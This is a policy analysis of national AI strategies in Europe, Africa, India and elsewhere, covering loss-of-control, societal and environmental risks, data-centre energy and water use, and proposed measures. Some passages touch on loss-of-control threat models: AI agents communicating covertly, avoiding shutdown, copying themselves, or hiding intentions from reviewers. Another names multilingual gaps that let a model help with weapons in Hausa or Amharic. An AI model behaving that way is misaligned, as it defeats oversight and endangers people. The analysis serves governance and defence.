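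The argument is stronger for strategies written since 2024, but it covers only part of the problem. Member states still run their own armed forces, unemployment benefits and emergency services, and the Act does not apply to AI used solely for defence or national security. Under the Code, companies must send incident reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. If an AI agent disabled the Danish power grid, a Danish authority might get a report within two days, but Danish engineers would have to restore the electricity, and the AI Act does not tell the government how to prepare for that.

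The EU can also revise the Act, as it did in 2026 with a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The European Commission had earlier given the starting dates as August 2026 and August 2027, and wanted the Act's implementation to be "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly". The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months respectively.

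The postponed rules include requirements for human oversight, so the delay affects control of AI in ordinary use as well as protection against discrimination. A government that had counted on these rules to protect job applicants must now wait for them, and it has little freedom to pass its own law in the meantime.

The simplification law changed the rules on frontier models much less. Article 51 had not been amended as of July 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule a few days after the simplification law entered into force. Relying on the EU has so far worked better for catastrophic risk than for some societal risks.

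The same law also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of global turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaking the rules on systemic risk. National authorities share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office, so each member state still needs its own staff and budget.

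A government that wants to leave frontier models to the EU could say so in one sentence of its strategy. It could use another to name the authority that will receive incident reports and decide how to respond to them. Readers could then tell that the government had left these models to the EU deliberately rather than overlooked them.

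## African governments and India: development first

African governments and Indian officials write about AI mainly as a way for their countries to develop faster, although an official Indian committee has also described loss of control and suggested safeguards against it. EU governments whose strategies leave out catastrophic risk can point to the AI Act, but African countries and India have no comparable law. They also have no companies that build frontier AI.

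### Thirteen strategies and 35 statements

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines two sets of official texts. The first is 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. The second is the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU, as available in mid-2026. The paper's introduction gives the number as twelve, but its list and results table both have 13 countries. These documents may not all be finished strategies, since Stanford HAI described South Africa as still drafting one.

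The two researchers divide AI's dangers into proximate and structural risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. In Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Structural risks may grow as AI becomes more capable, and are hard to deal with once they appear. They include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Because the structural group combines societal risks with loss of control, a finding that governments neglect it does not show which of the two they neglect more.

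Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full because they considered the collection too small and varied for automated analysis. They coded each strategy on four points:

- its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious)
- its emphasis on development
- the prominence of safety and risk
- how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement

They sorted the speeches and statements into three postures. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine high ambitions with a fuller discussion of risk.

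Every strategy scored high for its emphasis on development. The prominence of safety varied much more:

| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in statements | Posture in statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
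| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not studied | Not studied |
| Uganda | Not studied | Low | Development champion |

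Nine countries appear in both sets. Safety was less prominent in the statements than in the strategy for four of them, and more prominent only for South Africa. Officials drafting a strategy may include paragraphs on risk that a minister speaking to investors would leave out. The researchers warn that strategies often contain aspirations that a government cannot soon carry out.

These scores reflect how prominent safety is in a strategy, not what the government promises to do about it, so they do not translate into the four coverage levels. A strategy with a long chapter of ethical principles could score "high" and still reach only level 1.

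### How far to trust the scores

The paper's text does not always match its table of strategies. Iluobe and Selvan write that Ethiopia, like Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, focuses heavily on adoption and economic opportunity, but they gave its strategy a medium-high score for safety. They describe Nigeria as intermediate, although its strategy shares the highest score. They place South Africa among the countries with more emphasis on governance, although its strategy scored below Ethiopia's.

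In all three cases, the text matches the statements more closely than it matches the strategies. Its groups match the three postures, except that they include Senegal and omit Uganda. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," but his government's strategy gives safety more space than such remarks suggest.

The scores also depend heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They report no independent second coder and no measure of agreement. The 35 statements average about three per government, so one unusually cautious speech could change the posture assigned to a country. The researchers argue that African governments should do more about AI safety, and they thank participants at an effective altruism conference, a movement in which many people prioritise existential risk. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but they would be more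 convincing if someone with no stake in the conclusion reproduced them.

The paper's most important finding is that structural risks are largely absent from both sets of texts. Readers cannot confirm this from the tables, because the safety score combines proximate and structural risks. The conclusion also overstates the finding by saying that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all" in the strategies. Kenya's strategy covers data colonialism and the power of online platforms, which both fit the paper's definition of structural risk. A safer conclusion is that a few governments write about dependence and corporate power, but sustained discussion of AI systems escaping control is rare.

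On the wide reading, some governments score slightly higher. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are at level 1 for loss of control because they signed the Bletchley Declaration, whatever their strategies contain.

### Morocco, Nigeria and Senegal

Morocco has the most cautious record in the study. Both its strategy and its statements scored high on safety, and it is the only government whose statements did not put high emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan say Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. They do not quote the relevant passages, so it is unclear whether Moroccan officials meant loss of control or more familiar risks.

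Nigeria's government wants AI to help create a trillion-dollar economy. Its strategy also sorts risks into categories and includes a formal framework for assessing them. The framework would reach level 2 for any risk that a named agency has to assess. Senegal's strategy is enthusiastic in tone, makes AI part of the national development agenda, and scored low on safety.

Senegal got the same score as Morocco and Nigeria for institutional detail, so its low safety score does not simply reflect a vague document. However, 12 of the 13 countries got that score for detail, which suggests that it was easy to achieve.

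### Data extraction and foreign dependence

Researchers who study AI in Africa have mostly written about harms that people there already experience. Iluobe and Selvan cite a 2020 paper by Gwagwa and colleagues and a 2025 report by Segun and colleagues on election disinformation, biased algorithms, misuse of surveillance and job losses. They also cite Ireri and colleagues, who found in 2026 that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, partly because people there use many languages and infrastructure is weaker.

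Data extraction and dependence on foreign companies are a further concern. Kenya's strategy uses the term "data colonialism", which usually means that foreign companies collect data from a country's people, build products with it abroad, and keep most of the profit. A country that relies on foreign models may also have to accept foreign rules for them, which Iluobe and Selvan call governance dependency. Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

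These works emphasize present harms and dependence, with much less about AI that nobody can control. Dependence is a reasonable worry, because a ministry that relies on an American model could lose access to it through export controls like those of June 2026, even if the model works perfectly. The works do not amount to a ranking of risks by African experts, and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues does not provide one either, because it had hardly any African participants.

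### Is AI safety a luxury good?

Governments may neglect AI safety because it is a luxury good, the economic term for something on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer. If so, the neglect would be excusable, because a government that is short of clinics, teachers and power stations has reason to leave safety until later. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, has argued that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people there lack access to electricity.

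Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but give two replies. One is that the most important risks for Africa are immediate. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. This is a good reply for near-term risks, but African governments already discuss those risks most. It is less convincing for loss of control, because an African government would have to pay for precautions now, while most of the benefit would go to the rest of the world, perhaps many years later.

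They also reply that politics partly creates the conflict between safety and opportunity. Optimistic rhetoric plays down the obstacles to using AI well, and large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. The evidence about firms comes from a general study of their power over policy, and the paper gives no example of a company shaping an African strategy. Firms that sell AI to ministries benefit when governments adopt it quickly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have warned publicly about catastrophe, so corporate influence does not easily explain why that warning is missing.

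If the luxury argument were right, richer countries should score higher on safety in the table. But the strategies of Ethiopia and Rwanda, which are among the poorest countries in the study, scored above those of Egypt and South Africa, which are much richer per head. With only 13 countries and one pair of coders, this is weak evidence against the argument. Wealth did not make much difference in Europe either, where none of the fears that Bucher and colleagues quoted from national strategies concerned losing control of AI.

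A more practical explanation in the same paper fits these cases better. Disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims, and officials can address them with familiar kinds of regulation. Politicians also have a personal interest because they could be the subject of fake videos. Officials have no such starting point for a runaway AI system or a slow concentration of power, and even those who take the danger seriously may not know what rule to write.

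### India's guidelines on loss of control

India's national AI strategy dates from 2018. The government published a more recent account of AI's risks in November 2025, written by a committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had appointed. In it, Ravindran, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, set out seven principles, which they call sutras, and six categories of risk:

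- malicious use, such as deepfakes and data poisoning
- bias and discrimination
- lack of transparency
- systemic risks, such as market concentration and geopolitical instability
- loss of control that could disrupt public order and safety
- threats to national security, including cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons

Eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the committee also warned that advanced AI systems might create covert ways of communicating with each other, which could lead to "disruptive loss of control".

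To prevent loss of control, the committee wants people to be able to review and override AI systems at critical decision points. For high-speed trading, where nobody can react in time, it suggests automatic circuit breakers or built-in limits instead. It also wants operators in critical sectors to test and monitor their systems, keep audit trails and have procedures for reporting problems. The committee prefers voluntary measures in most areas, but it recommends that the government require human oversight, especially where AI runs critical infrastructure.

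These safeguards are useful when an operator's own system starts to misbehave. They would help much less against a model that hides its intentions from the people reviewing its work, or one that attacks from outside. The emergency stop that China's standards committee proposed has the same weakness.

India's guidelines barely reach level 2 on loss of control by the standard applied to the Chinese framework, because they specify safeguards and the sectors that need them. But the committee's action plan contains no item on human oversight, so no ministry has a deadline for it. The tasks proposed for India's AI Safety Institute include work on tools for reducing bias and explaining a model's outputs, but no specific test for loss of control. The guidelines are also only recommendations to the government.

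The committee was inconsistent about how much loss of control matters. Its ten-point overview near the beginning lists the other five categories of risk but omits this one. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), includes it, along with the recommendation on human oversight.

The guidelines are more concrete on some societal harms. The committee wants the law on prenatal testing reviewed, because someone could use AI that reads medical scans to learn a foetus's sex and then have an unlawful abortion. It is also concerned about recommendation algorithms that exploit children's developing brains and about sexual deepfakes of women. Mass unemployment is not among the six categories. The committee expects that wider use of AI will create jobs, and it gives the safety institute the task of forecasting AI's effects on labour.

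### Access and jobs before frontier risk

One of the committee's seven sutras is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation comes before caution when other things are equal. The committee says regulators should prioritize "real and present harm" and threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and avoid licensing unless it is necessary.

The committee also wants India to assess risks using evidence of real-world harm. This is reasonable for deepfakes, whose victims officials can count, but it is a poor way to assess a catastrophe that has never happened. In the case of extinction, the evidence would come too late to use.

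S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the ministry, described the New Delhi summit in similar terms two months before it took place. He said in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025) that the organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" and wanted to focus on what AI could do for human development. He saw AI as probably India's one opportunity to skip stages of development that richer countries went through.

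Krishnan also argued that AI threatens mainly white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India than in richer countries. At the summit he told the audience not to expect "a massive negative impact of AI on jobs" (People Matters, 2026). But even a small share of the Indian workforce is many people. More than six million work in the country's technology and AI sector, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Goswami and colleagues predict with high confidence that AI will restructure customer service, administration and entry-level IT services, the kind of work many Indian firms do for foreign clients.

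Public spending follows the same priorities. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.25 billion over five years, much of it for computing power, data, models and training. The mission also includes the AI Safety Institute, but Goswami and colleagues found that India's plans for governing AI lack dedicated funding for enforcement.

Some Indian officials have not accepted this order of priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and that another official thought the ministry was "not doing enough" about AI's risks. At the New Delhi summit, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked experts for concrete proposals for making AI safe, according to Bhavsar.

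The government moved towards regulation in 2026. In April it set up a body to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The committee had proposed calling it the AI Governance Group, but the ministry named it the AI Governance and Economic Group. The group was set to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models, as Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*.

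In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within 30 days, but expected industry to do most of the work (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*). About two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). This was a clear change from the guidelines, which had described a separate law as unnecessary at that stage.

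Outlook Business' *Govt To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper In A Month* lists safety, skills, access, deepfakes and psychological harm among the subjects of the planned rules. "Safety" could include loss of control, but the examples are mostly harms to users.

Dependence on foreign companies has become a more prominent concern. In October Krishnan warned that proprietary models could transfer Indian data abroad and learn from it, and wanted India to develop its own technology to preserve its "strategic autonomy". Financial Express reports that India is turning to open-weight models, which can run without sending data out of the country. This gives the government a reason to oppose limits on releasing model weights.

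### What countries without frontier developers can do

American companies develop all frontier models, according to Goswami and colleagues. The governments of Ghana and India cannot order those companies to stop. Both governments could still reduce existential risk slightly by helping to discover dangerous behaviour early and by making it harder for a runaway system to find computers to run on.

African governments could usefully test models in local languages. If tests designed elsewhere do not transfer well to African settings, a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon in English might comply in Hausa or Amharic. Anyone in the world with translation software could then exploit the weakness. A small team of speakers with some technical training could look for these failures and report them to the developer and to other countries' safety institutes. The team would need specialist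 advice and strict secrecy about the results, but the country would not need its own frontier model.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. India plans to allow only approved companies to bid for public AI projects. It could approve only companies that report serious incidents within a few days and let the AI Safety Institute test their models. India has some bargaining power because it has the second-largest number of ChatGPT users in the world. Benin or Mauritania would have much less, but African Union members could set common conditions, so a company that refused them would lose many customers at once.

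A model that has copied itself still needs computers to run on. Countries that attract data centres could require operators to check who rents large amounts of computing power, investigate unexplained use and be able to cut off a customer quickly. India could make its 20-year tax holiday for data centres conditional on these measures. It could begin with the companies that supply more than 38,000 subsidised processors under the IndiaAI Mission. The measures would help only if most host countries adopted them, since a runaway system or a criminal could otherwise use computers elsewhere.

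Sharing incident reports would help other countries too. Ravindran and colleagues proposed a national database where organisations could report harm without fear of penalties. If it also included near misses, such as an AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown, researchers abroad might recognise a pattern that is not visible in any one country's reports. At home, operators of power grids and hospitals could practise working without AI. This would limit the damage from a runaway system, as well as from ordinary cyberattacks and software faults.

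Britain wants the G20 to agree on AI safety principles in 2027. India, South Africa and the AU are all members, and they could also offer to support testing and incident reporting in return for access to computing power and a role in designing the tests. Iluobe and Selvan also want African governments to take part in international safety forums now, because institutions and standards are harder to change once established.

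None of these measures would stop a company elsewhere from building a system that nobody can control, and cutting off a data centre might not stop a sufficiently capable one. For a poor country, the best first measures are therefore those worth their cost even if existential risk turns out to be very small, such as incident reporting and manual controls for the power grid. The luxury argument is weak against these because they also protect people from failures and attacks that are already common.

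## Energy, water and minerals in national AI strategies

Countries that host data centres have to meet the centres' demand for electricity and water, even when the AI companies are based elsewhere. Most governments mention the environment in their AI strategies, but usually because they hope AI will help protect it. Few describe what AI itself consumes, and most binding rules are in separate laws.

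### From the mine to the scrapheap

Chips, circuit boards and batteries require minerals such as gold, lithium and cassiterite, the main ore of tin. Chip factories also use a great deal of electricity and ultrapure water. Farid, Towkee and Nasreen (2026), in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, report that at least 40 per cent of existing chip factories are in areas likely to face high or extremely high water stress by 2030.

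The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where companies train AI models and run them for customers. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Operators can remove the heat by evaporating water, often from the local supply, or by air cooling, which usually takes more electricity. Many power stations evaporate water too, so a data centre that switches to air cooling may cause a power station elsewhere to use more water.

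Operators replace the servers after a few years, and the old ones become electronic waste. Europe has exported some of its waste to Ghana, according to *The sustainability of AI beyond regulation* (2024), a commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation.

Data centres' water use is less well documented than their energy use. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure*, used a language model to help sort 12,825 studies. About 71 per cent of the studies on energy in data centres reported direct energy use, but only 25 per cent of those on water reported direct water use. Of the 856 water studies, 21 counted the water needed to generate the electricity, and fewer than 2 per cent assessed the pressure on nearby water supplies. Governments would therefore find little research to help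 them judge whether a particular aquifer could support a data centre.

### How much electricity and water

The best figures are for electricity, and they cover all data centres, including those that handle email, video and banking. The table gives estimates from earlier work cited by Huang et al. and Farid et al. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| What data centres use | Estimate |
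|---|---|
| Electricity, world, 2024 | 415 TWh (1.5% of the total) |
| Electricity, world, forecast for 2030 | 945 TWh |
| Electricity, United States, 2024 | 192 TWh (4.7% of the total) |
| Electricity, United States, forecast for 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh |
| Electricity, United States, forecast for 2030 | 649 TWh (11.8% of the total) |
| Water used on site, United States, 2023 | 66 billion litres |
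| Water used indirectly, United States, 2023 | About 800 billion litres |

The forecasts are much less certain than the estimates for past years. For 2028, the upper end of the American range is almost twice the lower end. The percentages for 2024 and 2030 also imply that total American electricity use would grow by about a third, from roughly 4,100 to 5,500 TWh. Either the forecasters expect other uses to rise rapidly as well, or the two percentages are based on totals counted in different ways.

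The water estimates are hard to reconcile. Farid and colleagues cite 513 billion litres for 2018, about a quarter of it used on site. That quarter, some 128 billion litres, is nearly twice the on-site figure for 2023, although the industry grew in between. The difference probably comes from the methods, because fewer than a third of operators measure how efficiently they use water and researchers have to estimate the rest.

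Outsiders can only estimate how much of these totals is due to AI. The energy needed to run a model varies more than 1,450-fold between tasks, so multiplying the number of requests by a typical energy figure can be very misleading. Some published figures for "AI" also seem to cover all data centres. For example, Farid and colleagues repeat a United Nations University projection that AI will cause emissions equivalent to 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dividing that by the 945 TWh forecast for all data centres gives 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the world average for electricity, so the projection may attribute every data centre's emissions to AI.

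### Two meanings of "sustainable AI"

Officials who write about sustainable AI may mean what researchers call "AI for sustainability", which is using AI for environmental ends such as predicting storms or managing a power grid. They may also mean "the sustainability of AI", which is reducing the resources that AI consumes. Only the second deals with a risk of AI, so a strategy with a long chapter on storm prediction could still score 0 for socio-ecological risk.

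In *Is the future of AI sustainable?*, Perucica and Andjelkovic examined the 38 national AI strategies they could find from before June 2021. Most governments recognised that AI could help the environment, and a few gave details. American officials wanted better predictions of hurricanes, and Chinese officials wanted AI to monitor air, water and soil. Egypt and Qatar made the environment a priority area. But almost no government except France and Japan recognised that an AI system has to be "sustainable by design", meaning that its developers limit the environmental harm from building and running it.

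Recognising this is weaker than requiring it, and of the two exceptions, France is more convincing than Japan. For France, the two researchers cite a 2018 report by a member of parliament, Cédric Villani, which has a whole part on AI and the environment and proposes "natively ecological AI". For Japan, they cite a 2017 call for the "environmental maintenance" of data held by industry, universities and government. That phrase may be a literal translation of a common Japanese expression for putting the right conditions in place. If so, it has nothing to do with nature, and France is the only clear exception.

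The word "sustainable" is similarly unclear elsewhere. In the Swedish and Lithuanian strategies, it appeared alongside common rules and ethical principles for AI. Estonian officials required projects to meet technical requirements for sustainability to receive funding, but in software that can simply mean that a system is easy to maintain.

The review may also have missed some early progress. It cites Germany's 2018 strategy, but the German government updated it in December 2020. According to the OECD, the update gave more prominence to environmental sustainability and climate protection.

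Later documents more often acknowledge the resources AI consumes. Denmark's 2019 AI strategy contains nothing on AI and the environment, but the government accepted in its 2022 digitalisation strategy that it needed to reduce the environmental impact of digital technology. Other EU governments have proposed strict environmental standards for data centres, electricity from fossil-free sources, or a fund for energy-efficient AI. India's governance committee encouraged smaller models that use fewer resources, a level 1 measure because nobody is required to build or buy them. Such provisions are still uncommon. Radu found sections on "green AI" in only a few strategies, and environmental harm was among the least covered risks in the archive that MIT and Georgetown researchers mapped.

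Some recent plans cover energy at length out of concern that AI will not get enough of it. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 proposes "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval and better access to power. The American AI Action Plan of the same year treats environmental permits mainly as an obstacle to building data centres and power stations.

### How Austria, France and Ireland play down the costs

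*(Re)framing Sustainability in National AI Strategies* (Maas, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compares seven official documents from three countries. The European Union wants to become greener and more digital at the same time, and calls this the "twin transition". Maas asks how national officials reconcile the two aims when digital technology itself uses so many resources.

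| Document | What it covers of the environmental costs |
|---|---|
| Austria, AI strategy, 2021 | Unspecified "potential dangers" of AI |
| Austria, guide to digital administration and ethics, 2023 | Resources used over a system's whole life, including cooling |
| Austria, updated AI strategy, 2024 | Climate neutrality, mainly in training and use |
| France, roadmap on digital technology and the environment, 2021 | Emissions, energy and resource extraction, from manufacture onwards |
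| France, report on the country's AI ambitions, 2024 | A growing impact, in general terms, and energy efficiency |
| Ireland, AI strategy, 2021 | Rising energy use, with more efficient systems as the answer |
| Ireland, updated AI strategy, 2024 | Rising demand for electricity |

Maas identifies four ways officials make AI's environmental harm seem smaller. First, they reduce "the environment" to energy and carbon emissions, leaving out mining, cooling water and waste. This makes renewable electricity look like a complete solution.

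National AI strategies also give other aims more weight. In 2021 French officials promoted "digital sobriety", which meant using less technology, keeping devices longer and choosing simpler tools where possible. By 2024 the emphasis had moved to digital sovereignty, and to adopting AI quickly so that France would not depend on others. The 2024 report still suggested that France could specialise in AI that uses less energy, but as a way to get ahead of competitors.

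A third method is to present AI as a remedy for environmental problems. Austria's 2021 strategy, which the climate ministry helped to write, calls AI a key technology for tackling climate change but never explains which of AI's own dangers the government had in mind. The last method is to leave the problem to others or to the future. The Irish government expected more efficient computers to limit AI's energy use and hoped that demand from data centres would attract investment in offshore wind farms.

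The two fullest accounts of environmental costs are in Austria's 2023 guide for civil servants and France's 2021 roadmap on digital technology in general. Neither is an AI strategy, so the countries do better when other documents are counted too, as Britain does on loss of control. Even the Austrian guide leaves sustainability out of its checklist for ethical AI, so a civil servant could complete the checklist without considering electricity or water.

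Maas also looked at who advises these governments. Austria's AI advisory board has 11 members and Ireland's has 14, with many lawyers, technologists and business people. Maas found nobody on either board with specific expertise in the environment or energy infrastructure. This is a plausible reason for the gaps, although Austria's board dates from 2024 and so cannot explain those in the country's 2021 strategy.

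The thesis shows what the documents contain more convincingly than it explains why. Maas writes of "strategic ignorance" but concedes that it is hard to tell from ordinary ignorance, and nothing in the seven texts shows that officials left out environmental impacts on purpose. Only one person read the documents, and all three countries are rich EU members. Ireland also has a newer strategy, which covers the period to 2030. In April 2026 Ireland's advisory council on economic and social policy, NESC, included environmental impacts among the risks of AI and called for AI to be used where it supports sustainability (*Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society*).

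### Chile and Brazil

The first AI strategies of Chile and Brazil, both from 2021, did not mention AI's high consumption of resources among its risks, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. This consumption is harder to overlook in the two countries because they supply raw materials as well as host data centres. Chile exports lithium, while Brazil produces gold and cassiterite, some of it from Indigenous land.

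Residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, opposed a Google data centre that would have taken its cooling water from the city's aquifer. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit so that officials could consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the application with air cooling. The residents succeeded through environmental law, without any help from Chile's AI strategy. The new design would spare the aquifer but probably put more demand on the power system.

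Chile's government updated its AI policy in 2024. That December it published a national plan for data centres, which aims to attract investment and make the industry more sustainable. The plan alone cannot stop a company from drilling a well, so a district like Cerrillos still depends on permits and the courts.

Brazil announced a new AI plan in July 2024, with about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years. The government promised to buy one of the world's most powerful supercomputers and run it on renewable energy. This is a level 2 provision, though a narrow one, because most of the AI Brazilians use runs on private companies' computers.

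Renewable electricity does not settle disputes over land and water either. In Caucaia, in the dry north-east, members of the Anacé, an Indigenous people, have protested against a data centre planned for TikTok, even though its developers intend to use wind power. The Heinrich Böll Foundation reports that some wind farms have themselves affected the water supply of Quilombola communities, whose founders had escaped from slavery. The commentary also notes that some Indigenous leaders want money for drones to patrol their land against illegal gold miners. A government could fund those drones as AI for the environment while the electronics industry went on buying the gold.

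### Rules with legal force

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. This is a level 3 provision because the Commission can fine companies that do not comply, but it does not limit how much energy a model can use. The public does not see the figure, and the requirement does not cover water or minerals.

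A separate EU law on energy efficiency does more for people who live near data centres, because it requires operators of larger sites to report their energy and water use every year. It sets no general limit on consumption either, but local officials would struggle to set a sensible limit without these figures.

Federal rules in the United States mostly make it easier to build data centres. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large ones, including those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. He also told agencies to make federal land available and to use exemptions from detailed environmental review. His order revoked President Biden's January 2025 order, which had offered federal sites for AI data centres if developers matched their demand with clean power. Trump's order has legal effect, but it earns no credit on the coverage scale because it weakens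 a protection.

State governments can still slow construction. Texas paused grid approvals in 2026, which can affect a developer much more than a reporting duty. A developer without a connection has to wait, build in another state or generate its own power. A 2025 Texas law also allows the grid operator to cut off large new users in an emergency. Both measures mainly protect the electricity supply and do not limit data centres' water use. A pause could also raise emissions if developers install gas generators while they wait.

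### Is the footprint too small to matter?

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI's energy and water use out of a national strategy. Data centres use 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of all the energy people use, so data centres account for about 0.3 per cent of total energy, and AI for only part of that. American data centres used 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, roughly half of what the country's public water systems supply in a single day. A government with few staff could sensibly deal with heating and farming first.

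The argument holds globally, but not in every country or region. Data centres use about 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity, and Maas links them to higher household bills and strain on the grid. In the United States, the West and Southwest have about 20 per cent of the country's servers but around 70 per cent of the industry's water footprint when weighted by local water scarcity. Huang and colleagues also cite an estimate that two-thirds of data centres built since 2022 are in areas of water stress.

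Most forecasters now expect data centres' demand to outpace gains in efficiency, though past gains offer some hope. Farid and colleagues note that between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose by about 550 per cent while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent. The energy needed for each unit of computing therefore fell by more than 80 per cent. Had that pace continued, governments could have relied on engineers to limit electricity use. Estimates for American data centres, however, rose by 9 per cent, from 176 TWh in 2023 to 192 TWh in 2024, although the exact rate is doubtful because the two figures come from different studies.

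AI could also save more energy than it uses, though the research supports this less strongly than it first appears to. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82 per cent presented the effects as mostly positive. Most of the studies looked at a single application, often one designed to save energy, and 92 per cent of those were positive. Only 11 per cent of the studies considered wider effects on the economy and people's behaviour, and 53 per cent of those were positive.

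The wider effects include rebound, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. For example, if AI cuts the fuel needed for each parcel delivery by 10 per cent, but cheaper delivery leads people to order 15 per cent more parcels, total fuel use rises by 3.5 per cent (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035), even though a study of the delivery software alone would show a saving.

The review counts studies rather than measuring carbon emissions, so it cannot show whether AI's overall effect is good or bad. It covers work published only up to the end of 2024, and fewer than 5 per cent of the environmental studies dealt with water. At most, it shows that large savings are possible in particular uses and that nobody has shown that they outweigh the harms.

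Governments can act without knowing the overall balance. The software that manages a power grid and the chatbot that writes advertisements are usually different systems, often in different buildings. A ministry can fund the grid software and still require the chatbot's data centre to report its water use.

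## Why governments leave these risks out, and whether they should

A government that leaves data centres out of its AI strategy ignores something it could measure. Leaving out loss of control and extinction is harder to judge, because officials may have defensible reasons for saying little about them, some to do with national interest and others with the evidence.

### Six explanations

Each explanation for the gap leads one to expect something different in the country cases:

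| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The danger is global, but AI's benefits are national | Small countries do least, and governments prefer promises that others must keep too |
| Governments fear losing a race | Leading countries avoid anything that slows their own companies |
| Officials doubt the evidence | Attention rises after incidents |
| Ministries lack staff and tools | Governments with more expertise do more |
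| Companies influence policy | Rules stay voluntary, especially where the companies are based |
| Security documents cover the subject | Strategies are silent, but security plans and agencies deal with loss of control |

Governments may leave a risk out of their AI strategies for different reasons than they fail to regulate it. Adding a sentence about loss of control costs a ministry almost nothing, so cost is a better explanation for the lack of rules than for the lack of a mention.

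The first explanation is that a small country would pay the full cost of a precaution but receive only a fraction of the benefit. Denmark has less than 0.1 per cent of the world's population. If a precaution cost Denmark €100 million and prevented expected harm worth €10 billion worldwide, the Danish share of the benefit would be about €7 million. Denmark would save money by letting others pay, and so would every other small country. This explanation fits most African governments, but not Britain, which has less than 1 per cent of the world's population and pays for what it calls the best-funded AI security institute anywhere. British ministers may count expertise and influence as national benefits. The explanation also assumes that officials knew of the danger and left it to others, and nothing quoted from the 22 European strategies suggests such a calculation.

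Fear of losing an AI race fits US policy well. The AI Action Plan is strictest on orders for synthetic DNA, where a rule doesn't slow AI companies down. The explanation fits China less well, because Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, China should find it easier than the United States to impose binding rules on its developers, yet it has no binding rule on loss of control either. Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire have no frontier developers to hold back, yet their strategies also scored low on safety. Their governments are more likely to fear adopting AI too late.

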